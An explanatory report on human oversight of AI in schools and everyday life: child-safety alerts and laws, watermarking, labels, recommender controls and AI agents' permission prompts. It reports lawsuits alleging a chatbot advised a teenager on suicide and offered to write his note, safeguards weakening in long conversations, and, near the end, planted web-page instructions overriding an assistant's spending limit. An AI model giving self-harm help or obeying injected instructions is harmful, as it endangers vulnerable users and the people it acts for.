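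With no adult present to give approval, products and laws rely on alerts, limits and logs instead. An alert notifies an adult when software detects signs of danger. A limit restricts how long, when or for what purposes a child can use the product. A log saves the conversation so that someone can read it later. Only an alert gives an adult a chance to step in while it matters, and only if the adult is awake to see it.

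### Twelve hundred alerts in ten months

Some of the best evidence on alerts comes from school monitoring software. Gaggle, an American product, can review the emails, documents, web links and calendar entries in a pupil's school account, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The monitoring software Gaggle alerted the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 from homework. These figures come from an Associated Press analysis of public records (Fortune, 2025). In one photography class, pupils had to go to the principal's office because the software had detected nudity.

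Roughly 400 alerts were therefore useful. Two false alarms for every useful alert isn't obviously a bad ratio when the subject may be suicide. At fifteen minutes per alert, staff would spend about 300 hours over the ten months, which a whole district could probably manage.

How much an alert harms a pupil depends on what happens next. If a counsellor asks her how she is, a false alarm is a little embarrassing. But some US states require schools to tell the police about any hint of violence. According to Futurism, Gaggle flagged about 500 students in Polk County, Florida, over four years, and the authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalised at least 72 of them, about one in seven. Some of them may well have needed urgent help, though the figure doesn't show how many. But a school should accept a smaller share of false alarms when its alerts go to the police.

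Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before it reaches a school. Lawrence students allege in a lawsuit that outside contractors do this work. Whoever the reviewers are, they let nonissues through in Lawrence. A stranger who reads "I don't want to be here any more" can't tell that it is a character's line in a short story for English, but the teacher who set the story would know at once. Software that checked the text against the assignment might have avoided many of the 200 homework alerts.

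The Lawrence figures also leave out the cases the software missed. Companies rarely publish how accurate their alerts are. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, the Associated Press found no independent research to confirm the industry's claims of having saved thousands of lives. A school could estimate how many cases the software misses by planting test messages, just as it can plant wrong marks to test a teacher.

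Alerts from a chatbot might be more accurate, because the software has the whole conversation and can ask a question before sending an alert. There would probably also be more of them, since people confide things in a chatbot that they wouldn't write in a history essay.

### The same message at turn 2 and turn 200

The chatbot replies before any adult sees an alert. A good reply takes the pupil seriously, gives no help with self-harm and directs her to a person. Several lawsuits allege much worse replies. One alleges, according to Mondaq, that ChatGPT advised a 16-year-old on ways to kill himself and offered to write his suicide note.

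Long conversations are harder to make safe than short ones. A language model calculates each reply from the conversation so far, so after 200 messages of role-play, its safety instructions are a small part of its input. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. In October 2025 it estimated that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. This was the company's own estimate, and newer models have since come out, so it is a poor guide to the chatbots pupils use now.

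Even if a chatbot replied safely to 95% of messages about self-harm, a pupil who sent 14 such messages would have only a 49% chance (0.95^14) of getting a safe reply every time, assuming the failures were independent. In practice the failures probably cluster, because a conversation that has gone wrong once tends to stay wrong. Fewer pupils would then get an unsafe reply, but those who did would get several.

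An independent tester could send the same message as the second turn of a conversation and as the two-hundredth, after ordinary homework talk, and compare the replies. The tester should also use conversations in which the pupil gradually stops mentioning friends, food and sleep but no single message is alarming, because a tool that looks only for alarming words would miss the change.

From July 2027, a 2025 California law known as SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service (LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025)). These counts are not the most useful data, because a rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 could mean that more users were in distress, that the software got better at detecting distress, or that it began to refer more users who were not in distress.

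### Time limits and parental controls

In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of video games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed more than seven billion hours of playtime and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Their data covered players of all ages, so a fall among children could have been hard to see. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a time limit works because the law requires it, and a child can get around one by borrowing an adult's account.

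Parental controls depend on parents turning them on, and few do. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. More parents may turn on chatbot controls, because they have read frightening stories about chatbots, but companies can't count on that.

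Controls can also be easy to avoid. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let parents set quiet hours and alert them if the system detects acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

California's newest law deals with the first problem better than the second. Senate Bill 1119, whose child-safety chapter is called Adam's Law, makes the protective settings the default, and only a parent who links an account can change them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 the defaults will limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications off. The 98% of families who never open the controls would therefore get the strictest settings, which is much better than relying on parents to turn protections on.

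The two-hour limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots can talk for six hours. Age checks matter more under this system than parents' choices, because a fourteen-year-old whom a company mistakes for an adult gets no limits.

A time limit can be dangerous if it ends a conversation at the wrong moment. If a product shuts off after 60 minutes and a pupil starts describing self-harm in the 59th, she is left alone. When time runs out, the product should end the ordinary conversation but still give the pupil a quick way to reach a helpline or a named adult. A supplier can build this easily if it plans for it before release.

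### What a teacher can learn from logs

Suppose thirty pupils each have one conversation with an AI tutor five evenings a week, for a total of 150 conversations. Their teacher has time to read ten, chosen at random. If one pupil wrote something worrying in one conversation that week, the teacher has a 10 in 150 chance, or about 7%, of reading it, possibly several days later.

Reviewers are much more likely to catch the AI tutor's own mistakes. If it explains common denominators badly in a fifth of conversations, the chance that at least one of the ten contains the bad explanation is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Reading logs is therefore a reasonable way to oversee the product but a very poor way to look after a particular child, though schools sometimes rely on it for both. The university tutors who reviewed chats for Faas and colleagues only had to oversee the product, and they still found the work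 dull.

Logs also provide evidence after something goes wrong. Adam's Law requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent of a serious threat, or if it knows that a child died or suffered serious self-harm because of those conversations. Without that duty, a company could delete the only record of its product's replies to the child.

### The laws on companion chatbots

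The first US laws on companion chatbots mainly required notices and referrals. Newer ones also restrict how the product behaves.

| Law | Notice that the user is talking to AI | When a user is in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243, since January 2026 | To anyone who might reasonably be misled. To known minors in every case, with a reminder and a suggested break at least every three hours | Refer the user to a crisis service |
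| California, Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | To children, repeated "periodically" in long conversations | Refer the child. If the threat is credible and imminent, tell a linked parent or give quick access to a helpline |
| New York, 2025 law | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user |
| New York, 2026 law, from January 2027 | No new timed notice, but the product must not deceive minors about being a machine | No new referral duty, but the product must not promote or assist self-harm |
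| China, since 15 July 2026 | To everyone, and again if a user seems dependent. A reminder about time every two hours | Calm the user and encourage her to seek help. In an extreme case, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | A notice for people who interact with AI | No specific duty for chatbots |

California's new law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder to take a break. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. Nothing in the law's text delays the deletion, so for six months California apparently won't require chatbots to remind children to take a break. The general crisis referral requirement stays in force throughout.

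New York's 2025 law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), protects adults as well as children and never requires a company to contact a parent. In the most serious cases, Adam's Law lets a company choose between notifying the parent and making it easy for the child to reach a helpline from her device. A company that wants to avoid parental alerts can therefore provide only the helpline option, and the adults in the child's life may never hear about the danger.

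China's rules require the most human involvement. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires companies to collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to under-14s. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. When any user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation.

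Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the rules it applies to anyone who uses the service continuously for two hours.

China's fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, though the authorities can also order a company to stop the service. New York can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and California up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional violation. An intentional violation affecting 1,000 children could cost a company up to $15 million in California.

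No EU law deals specifically with companion chatbots. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The European Commission had planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act late in 2026, which could cover addictive design. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties under the act for some time.

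The US Congress hasn't acted. A 2025 bill, the GUARD Act, would have banned AI companions for minors and required all chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to an AI.

### "I'm proud of you" in New York

It is unclear whether these laws cover an AI tutor. China's rules exclude education services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) notes that the boundary isn't always clear. A tutor that only discusses fractions probably falls outside California's definition, but one that has a name, remembers the pupil's birthday and asks about her day may well fall within it.

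New York's 2026 law is far broader. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out that it covers conversational tools whose makers never intended them as companions. Suppose a maths tutor greets a twelve-year-old with "Hello again! I'm your tutor, and I'm proud of how brave you were yesterday." Under the bill that the governor signed, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), this might break four rules:

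- It suggests that the software has human emotions.
- It implies a professional relationship, or that the software is an authority figure.
- It may count as flattery.
- It may use personal information from an earlier session.

The same company might avoid all four by restricting the tutor to maths, because the law exempts research or technical assistance that can't stray from its purpose, though it is unclear whether teaching counts as either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told reporters that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined (Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026)). Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it the country's strongest AI safety bill for children. Both could well be right, because a vague ban can make companies more cautious than a precise one would, although some harmless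 encouragement may be lost as well.

New York's law bars a chatbot for minors from using anything a child told it about her mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This stops the product from deepening her attachment by recalling her secrets, but it could backfire. If she writes on Monday that she has hurt herself and on Tuesday that she "did it again", a chatbot that follows the rule literally has to respond as if she had never sent Monday's message. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its restriction on memory. New York's attorney general can make rules under the law, and a similar exemption should be among the first.

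### Does a reminder that it's a machine help?

Lawmakers commonly require periodic reminders, but there is little evidence that these reduce attachment or harm. The intervals also look arbitrary. The GUARD Act proposed 30 minutes, China chose two hours, and New York and California chose three. The laws in China, New York and California don't include a reason for the interval.

Many heavy users will never reach the three-hour threshold for a reminder. A pupil who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night spends about 243 hours a year with it without ever seeing one. In New York she would see a notice at the start of each night's conversation, but she would probably pay it little attention.

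Surveys cited by Scary Mommy found that many 11-to-16-year-olds attribute consciousness and emotions to chatbots. A reminder could work by correcting this false belief, but "you are talking to AI" doesn't rule out that the AI has feelings. These children would need a more specific notice, such as "This program can't miss you when you're away."

Adults can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a program. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. One anecdote doesn't prove much, but she probably would have learned nothing from a pop-up saying that ELIZA was a program.

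*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives some idea of how attachment might develop. It randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health. But people with a stronger wish for connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with other people.

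This could mean that reminders would help if they made the chatbot seem less human. But it could also mean that they would be least effective for lonely people, who need them most but have a motive to ignore them. The experiment can't settle the question because it compared a chatbot with games, not chatbots with and without reminders. It also lasted only three weeks, so it may not show the effects of a year of nightly use.

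A badly timed reminder that a chatbot is not a person might do harm. A pupil who has just written that nobody cares about her could read it as one more rejection. At that point, a way to reach a person would be much more useful to her.

Companies could test fairly cheaply whether reminders help chatbot users, since they already compare versions of their products on large groups of users. One group could get no reminder beyond the legal minimum, another a statement that the chatbot is AI, and a third a suggestion to stop and message a friend. Researchers would need to track how much time users spent with people as well as how long they chatted, because a reminder that shortens sessions but leaves someone lonelier hasn't worked. They would also need approval from an ethics board and, for children, parents' consent. Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to keep the reminders, since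 they cost almost nothing, but not to count them as protection.

Breaks and session limits are easier to justify than bare statements of fact, because they at least interrupt the conversation. Adam's Law moves in this direction and also restricts behaviour that might produce the attachment, such as simulating romance, claiming a special understanding of the child, and discouraging breaks.

### A child who knows that someone is reading

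Software has to examine what a child writes before it can send an alert, and someone has to store those messages to keep a log. The pupils these measures are meant to protect may respond by writing less.

Pupils' willingness to confide in an AI tutor matters even to a school that cares only about safety. Suppose half of the pupils in distress would still confide in a tutor that they know may send alerts, and the software catches 80% of those who do. It then finds 40% of pupils in distress. A stricter version catches 90% of those who confide, but its reputation puts off more pupils, so only 40% of those in distress still confide and it finds 36%. The supplier's test results improve, but the school finds fewer pupils in distress. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good ones, because it is very hard to count the messages that pupils decide not to write.

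School monitoring has exposed private details about students' sexuality, according to research by the Center for Democracy & Technology cited by the Knight Institute. Student journalists in Lawrence persuaded their school to exclude their files from the monitoring software Gaggle, arguing that monitoring would discourage critical reporting on district staff. Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes a school board that dropped its monitoring software after a student raised the loss of trust in teachers, because the board decided the software wasn't worth the damage to pupils' relationships with adults.

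A pupil who loses trust in a monitored tutor may confide in a friend or a school counsellor, which would be a good result. But she may instead move to a companion app with no alerts on her own phone, and the school would never know.

In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the main treaty on children's rights, accepted that children need protection online but said that surveillance of them shouldn't be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and should use the least intrusive means. It also warned that careless monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline. Software that scans every pupil's documents all year is hard to reconcile with this position. A tutor that sends an alert only when a pupil describes a serious and immediate danger, and tells her in advance that it will, is easier to reconcile with it.

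Schools may be blamed however closely they monitor students. A district that misses a warning in its own system has to answer to the student's family, and one that monitors everybody may be sued, as Lawrence was by students over what they called "drag-net searches" (Lawrence Journal-World). The district denies violating anyone's rights. It signed a $162,000 contract for the monitoring software Gaggle in 2023 and did not renew it when it ended in summer 2025, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

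Some parents want to know at once if their child is in danger, and Adam's Law gives them a right to sue if a violation of its main safeguards harms the child. Others object to the monitoring itself. Several told the Associated Press that their child's school hadn't mentioned the software or had buried it in a long form. One father in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked the district to let his children opt out, without success. Secrecy is the least defensible part of this, because a school that is confident in its reasons for monitoring should be able to explain them in a short letter.

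### Designs that need less surveillance

Some of the conflict comes from poor design, and suppliers can reduce it in several ways.

Adam's Law requires a company to tell a child with a linked account in advance that it may notify a parent, and to tell her again when it does. This is fairer than a secret alert, and it gives her a chance to speak to her parent first. The company should not notify the parent if doing so could expose her to serious harm. That exception is essential because some children are in distress because of a parent, and software will often be unable to tell when that is the case. If a pupil writes "I can't go home tonight", the safest person to alert is probably a trained person outside the family, which in a school would be the safeguarding lead.

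Letting the child name an adult in advance would also help. China's rules allow an emergency contact instead of the guardian, but they don't give the child a right to choose one. A child might be more honest with an aunt or a youth worker than with a parent. Schools and parents would have to approve the choice, since a fourteen-year-old might name someone unsuitable, such as a boyfriend.

The alert can contain less information. "Possible self-harm, urgent, 21:40" is enough for an adult to act on, and the pupil can then decide how much more to tell. If the adult needs the transcript, the system can require her to record why she opened it, just as English guidance has teachers record a reason for overriding a time limit.

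It would cost even less for an AI tutor to always show a button that connects a pupil to a confidential helpline, outside the school's logs. Nobody at school would know whether she pressed it, and a school that wants to be certain she is safe will dislike that. But a child who won't speak to any adult she knows may still use it.

Suppliers can also do far more of the checking without involving real children. New York's 2026 law mostly regulates what the chatbot produces, so a tester can pose as a lonely twelve-year-old in 10,000 scripted conversations and count how often the chatbot flatters the user, asks her to keep a secret or says it loves her. This testing can find most of the product's faults before release without anyone reading pupils' messages. After release, the supplier can use software to scan the chatbot's replies for the same faults and leave pupils' messages out of the reports.

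This kind of testing would catch a tutor that behaves badly towards a child, but it wouldn't identify a child who tells a well-behaved tutor that she is in danger from something else. Software has to recognise her message when she writes it, and a person has to be on duty to answer.

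## Everyday life: notices, labels, recommendations and assistants that act

When an adult asks a shop's chatbot about a refund, scrolls through videos or uses an assistant to book a hotel, she is the only person overseeing the system, usually without training or documentation. EU law helps her mainly through notices and labels, which Article 50 of the AI Act requires whether or not a system is high-risk.

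### Article 50, duty by duty

The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page contains five duties. Each has an exception for law enforcement, and most have others:

| Duty | Who owes it | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter the input |
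| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | None |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

All five transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026, except that generative systems already on the market have until 2 December to start marking their output. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

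Two non-binding texts give more detail. One is the Commission's guidelines, whose content it approved on 20 July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted. The other is a voluntary code for marking and labelling, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but not conclusive proof. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The makers of Grok and DeepSeek weren't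 on the list.

### The chatbot called Sophie

Suppose a dentist's website has a chat window where "Sophie" offers appointments. The software company must make sure patients know from the first exchange that Sophie is an AI system. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, neither a line in the terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assist" is enough. The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It might cover a coding tool for professional programmers, but it is harder for a company to use if the audience is likely to include children or elderly people.

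No notice is necessary if a receptionist properly reviews each AI-drafted reply and sends it herself, because the patient is dealing with her. The same reasoning seems to cover a teacher who edits an AI draft of an email to a parent.

A notice can also contain little information. Article 50 requires a shop whose cameras guess customers' moods to tell them that the system is running, but doesn't require it to explain why. Giving notice also doesn't make the cameras lawful.

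### Deepfakes and unlabelled text

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It doesn't have to show a particular person, and the maker's intentions don't matter. A convincing video of a flood in a plausible town can count, but a video of a dragon over the same town would not, because viewers wouldn't take it as authentic.

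The deployer must disclose a deepfake in a form people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark isn't enough. The code offers an EU icon, with separate versions for fully generated and modified content. For video, the label appears at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that labelling only in the end credits doesn't comply. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer.

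The largest gap is personal use. A pupil who makes a fake video of her head teacher for fun and posts it is not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require her to label it, although other laws may forbid the video. The company that made the tool still has to mark the file. An influencer who regularly earns money from such videos is a deployer and must label them.

For text, human oversight can replace labelling. A council that publishes an AI-written article on flood risk must label it unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and somebody is legally responsible for publishing it. Spell-checking doesn't count as review, and if AI makes a substantive edit after the review, the article needs a label again. Under the code, publishers should document the review.

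This exception is reasonable for a newspaper, which is already responsible for what it prints, but a reader can't tell how good the review was. If an article has no label, a person may have written it, an editor may have checked AI-written text closely or barely at all, or the publisher may have broken the law.

### A signed statement inside the file

The code's basic approach is to mark content in two layers, because no single technique currently meets the Act's requirements for most content. The first layer is signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the content.

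When an image generator finishes a picture, it calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone changes the file. It attaches a statement such as "AI-generated, 3 November, 14:05" and uses a secret key to sign the statement and hash together. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the picture still matches the hash. If somebody edits the statement to say "photograph", the check fails.

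The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is accurate. The news industry's technical body IPTC (2026) says that only one existing technology, C2PA, meets the code's criteria for this layer, although the code doesn't name it. Massin (2026) says in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google is adopting C2PA alongside its own watermark, SynthID.

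Signed metadata can also expose people. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that the second draft of the code mentioned privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely used layer. Someone who edits footage of police violence with an AI tool might reasonably worry about what the file records. The final code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive details out of any richer metadata they add.

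Ordinary handling can remove metadata, such as when a website strips it from an upload, and the picture then looks like any unmarked file. The second layer, an imperceptible watermark, is part of the content, so it should survive more kinds of handling, though no watermark survives all of them.

### Counting green words

Plain text pasted into a chat can't carry metadata, so it has only the watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens.

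In text without the watermark, about half the words are green by chance. If *g* of *n* words are green, the surplus in standard deviations is

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

Suppose 140 of 200 words are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50 = 7.07, so *z* = 40 / 7.07 = 5.7. Unmarked text would reach 140 less than once in 100 million tries. Now suppose 14 of 20 words are green. The share is still 70%, but *z* = 4 / 2.24 = 1.8, and unmarked text would reach 14 about once in 17 tries. A teacher who used that threshold on one 20-word answer from each of thirty honest pupils could expect to accuse one or two of them.

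| Words | Green words at 70% | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 |

The code exempts text under 200 tokens, which Paul, Weiss put at about 150 words. A watermark is also harder to detect when the model has little choice of words, as when it lists the planets. If only 60% of 200 words are green, *z* falls to 2.8. Mixed authorship also lowers *z*. An essay with 200 watermarked words and 600 of the pupil's own would have about 440 green words out of 800, which again gives 2.8. A detector could test passages separately, but the more it tests, the more often one will look watermarked by chance.

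Watermark detection is still better evidence than the AI-text detectors that some schools use. Its false positive rate can be calculated mathematically and doesn't depend on whether a pupil writes in a second language. The code calls detection without marks "forensic" and treats it as optional because its drafters didn't think it was mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

Schools may be able to use the better tool. Signatories can restrict their plain-text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, but these include educational organisations, which must get free access. For now, a teacher would have to query each company's detector separately because each has its own key. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

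A missing watermark doesn't prove that a pupil worked without AI, because she may have used a model that doesn't add one. A watermark shows that a model produced some of the words, but the pupil may not have broken a rule. Orrick reads the guidelines as exempting grammar correction but not translation, so a pupil who drafts her essay in Polish and has AI translate it may hand in watermarked text that expresses her own ideas.

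The code is weaker on how well these measures must work. It calls for "low error rates" without giving a figure, and lets companies test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two signatories could therefore use detectors with very different error rates and both comply.

### What a label does to the reader

A label should help people distrust false content without making them distrust true content. An "AI-generated" label isn't well suited to this because it indicates how the content was made, not whether it is accurate.

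Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested "AI-generated" labels on 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. People were sceptical largely because they assumed that AI had done all the writing without human supervision. The EU's separate icon for modified content might therefore prevent some needless distrust, if people learn what it means.

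Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question. Some saw it labeled as written by AI, some as written by a human expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by about ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed the label they saw.

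This isn't necessarily a failure. A good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, and the reader can assess it. She can't do that with a video of an event she didn't witness, so the label matters more there. But Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) that a fake video of someone confessing still influenced judgements of guilt, even among people who accepted the warning that it was fake.

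Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. In one, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. A teacher who expects pupils to find out is therefore better off telling them first, but one who expects to go undetected has a reason not to tell them. This is an argument for making disclosure a legal duty rather than leaving it voluntary.

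Labels may also change how people see the unlabelled content nearby. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, attached warnings to some false headlines and left others bare. These were fact-checkers' warnings, not AI labels:

| False headlines | Share that people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No warnings on any headline | 29.8% |
| Warned, when some others had no warning | 16.1% |
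| Not warned, when some others had a warning | 36.2% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them, but people apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. AI labels could have a similar effect. If the large companies mark their images and a fraudster uses a tool that doesn't, the fraudster's picture may look more genuine than it would if no images were labelled. In the same research, labelling true headlines as true brought the figure for unmarked false ones down to 26.9%. That supports signing real photographs in the camera, so that people see an unmarked image as unverified rather than genuine.

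### Why this video?

Recommender systems mostly fall outside the marking duty because they arrange existing content rather than generate it. The EU's Digital Services Act covers them. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters that decide what people see, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

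The first duty produces documentation that hardly anyone opens and that doesn't explain individual recommendations. "We rank videos by how long we expect you to watch them" may be true, but a fifteen-year-old can't learn from it why she has seen eleven videos about dieting tonight.

The second duty gives her an option she can use. Reliable figures on how many people choose it are hard to find, and platforms have had little reason to make choosing it easy. In October 2025, in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram easy to reach and to remember the user's choice. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed. Low use under those conditions wouldn't show that people don't want the option.

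The evidence is better on what happens when people do get a feed without profiling. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved a random half of consenting American users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which a company will see as a sign of a worse product but a parent may see as the main benefit. A feed without profiling isn't automatically healthier, though. The chronological feed also contained more untrustworthy content, and the change had no significant effect on political attitudes.

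Smaller controls can also work poorly. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla collected data from 22,722 volunteers on YouTube. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" about 43%. The "Not interested" button comes close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A regulator could ask platforms to publish the percentage of unwanted recommendations each button prevents, along with the number of people who use the non-profiled feed.

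### Thermostats and gas boilers

Smart-home products get even lighter treatment. Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, most fall outside the high-risk class if they exist for comfort, convenience or efficiency and a failure would mean only a cold room or a larger bill (Mondaq, 2026). Products whose failure could hurt someone are the exception. For example, software that tunes the burner in a gas appliance can be a safety component, even if the company sells it as a way to save energy, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. High-risk duties for products of this kind start on 2 August 2028.

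This line makes sense for a thermostat, which the owner can turn down by hand. A speaker that talks still needs a notice under Article 50 unless it is obviously AI. But the draft's test concerns physical safety, and many of the mistakes a home assistant can now make involve money and messages.

### An assistant with a credit card

Suppose a parent asks an assistant to buy football boots for under €60, book two nights in a hotel near the tournament, and tell the coach that her daughter will miss training for a medical appointment. The assistant could order the wrong size, book the wrong weekend, or send the message to all 24 families in the team's group.

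The guidelines require the assistant to tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts, which helps the coach. The parent needs a way to stop the mistake, usually a confirmation prompt before each step.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming assistant approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request have little reason to keep reading them. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) measured attention directly. It found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of survey respondents could answer all the questions about what the permissions meant.

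*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the programming assistant run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A parent who has handed over the booking so that she can cook dinner can't watch the assistant the way a programmer at her desk can.

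Prompts can still work, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of security certificate warnings, many of which were false alarms, but past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People may well pay attention to a warning that is rare and usually right.

There are several other ways to control the assistant:

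| Control | The €60 boots | The hotel | The message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before every step | Works if she reads it | Works if she reads it | Works if she reads it |
| Spending limit | Caps the loss, but allows the wrong size | Caps the loss, but allows the wrong weekend | No help |
| Undo | Good, because she can usually return them | Only if the booking is refundable | Only for a short delay before sending |
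| Prompt only before irreversible acts | No prompt | Prompt if it is non-refundable | Prompt |

A spending limit needs no attention once she has set it. It works best if the bank or payment service enforces it, because an assistant that reads web pages can come across hidden instructions planted by a fraudster, and these may override a limit that exists only in the assistant's own instructions. Undo is even more convenient, because she has to act only when something goes wrong. But she has to notice the mistake in time, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as telling 24 families about a medical appointment.

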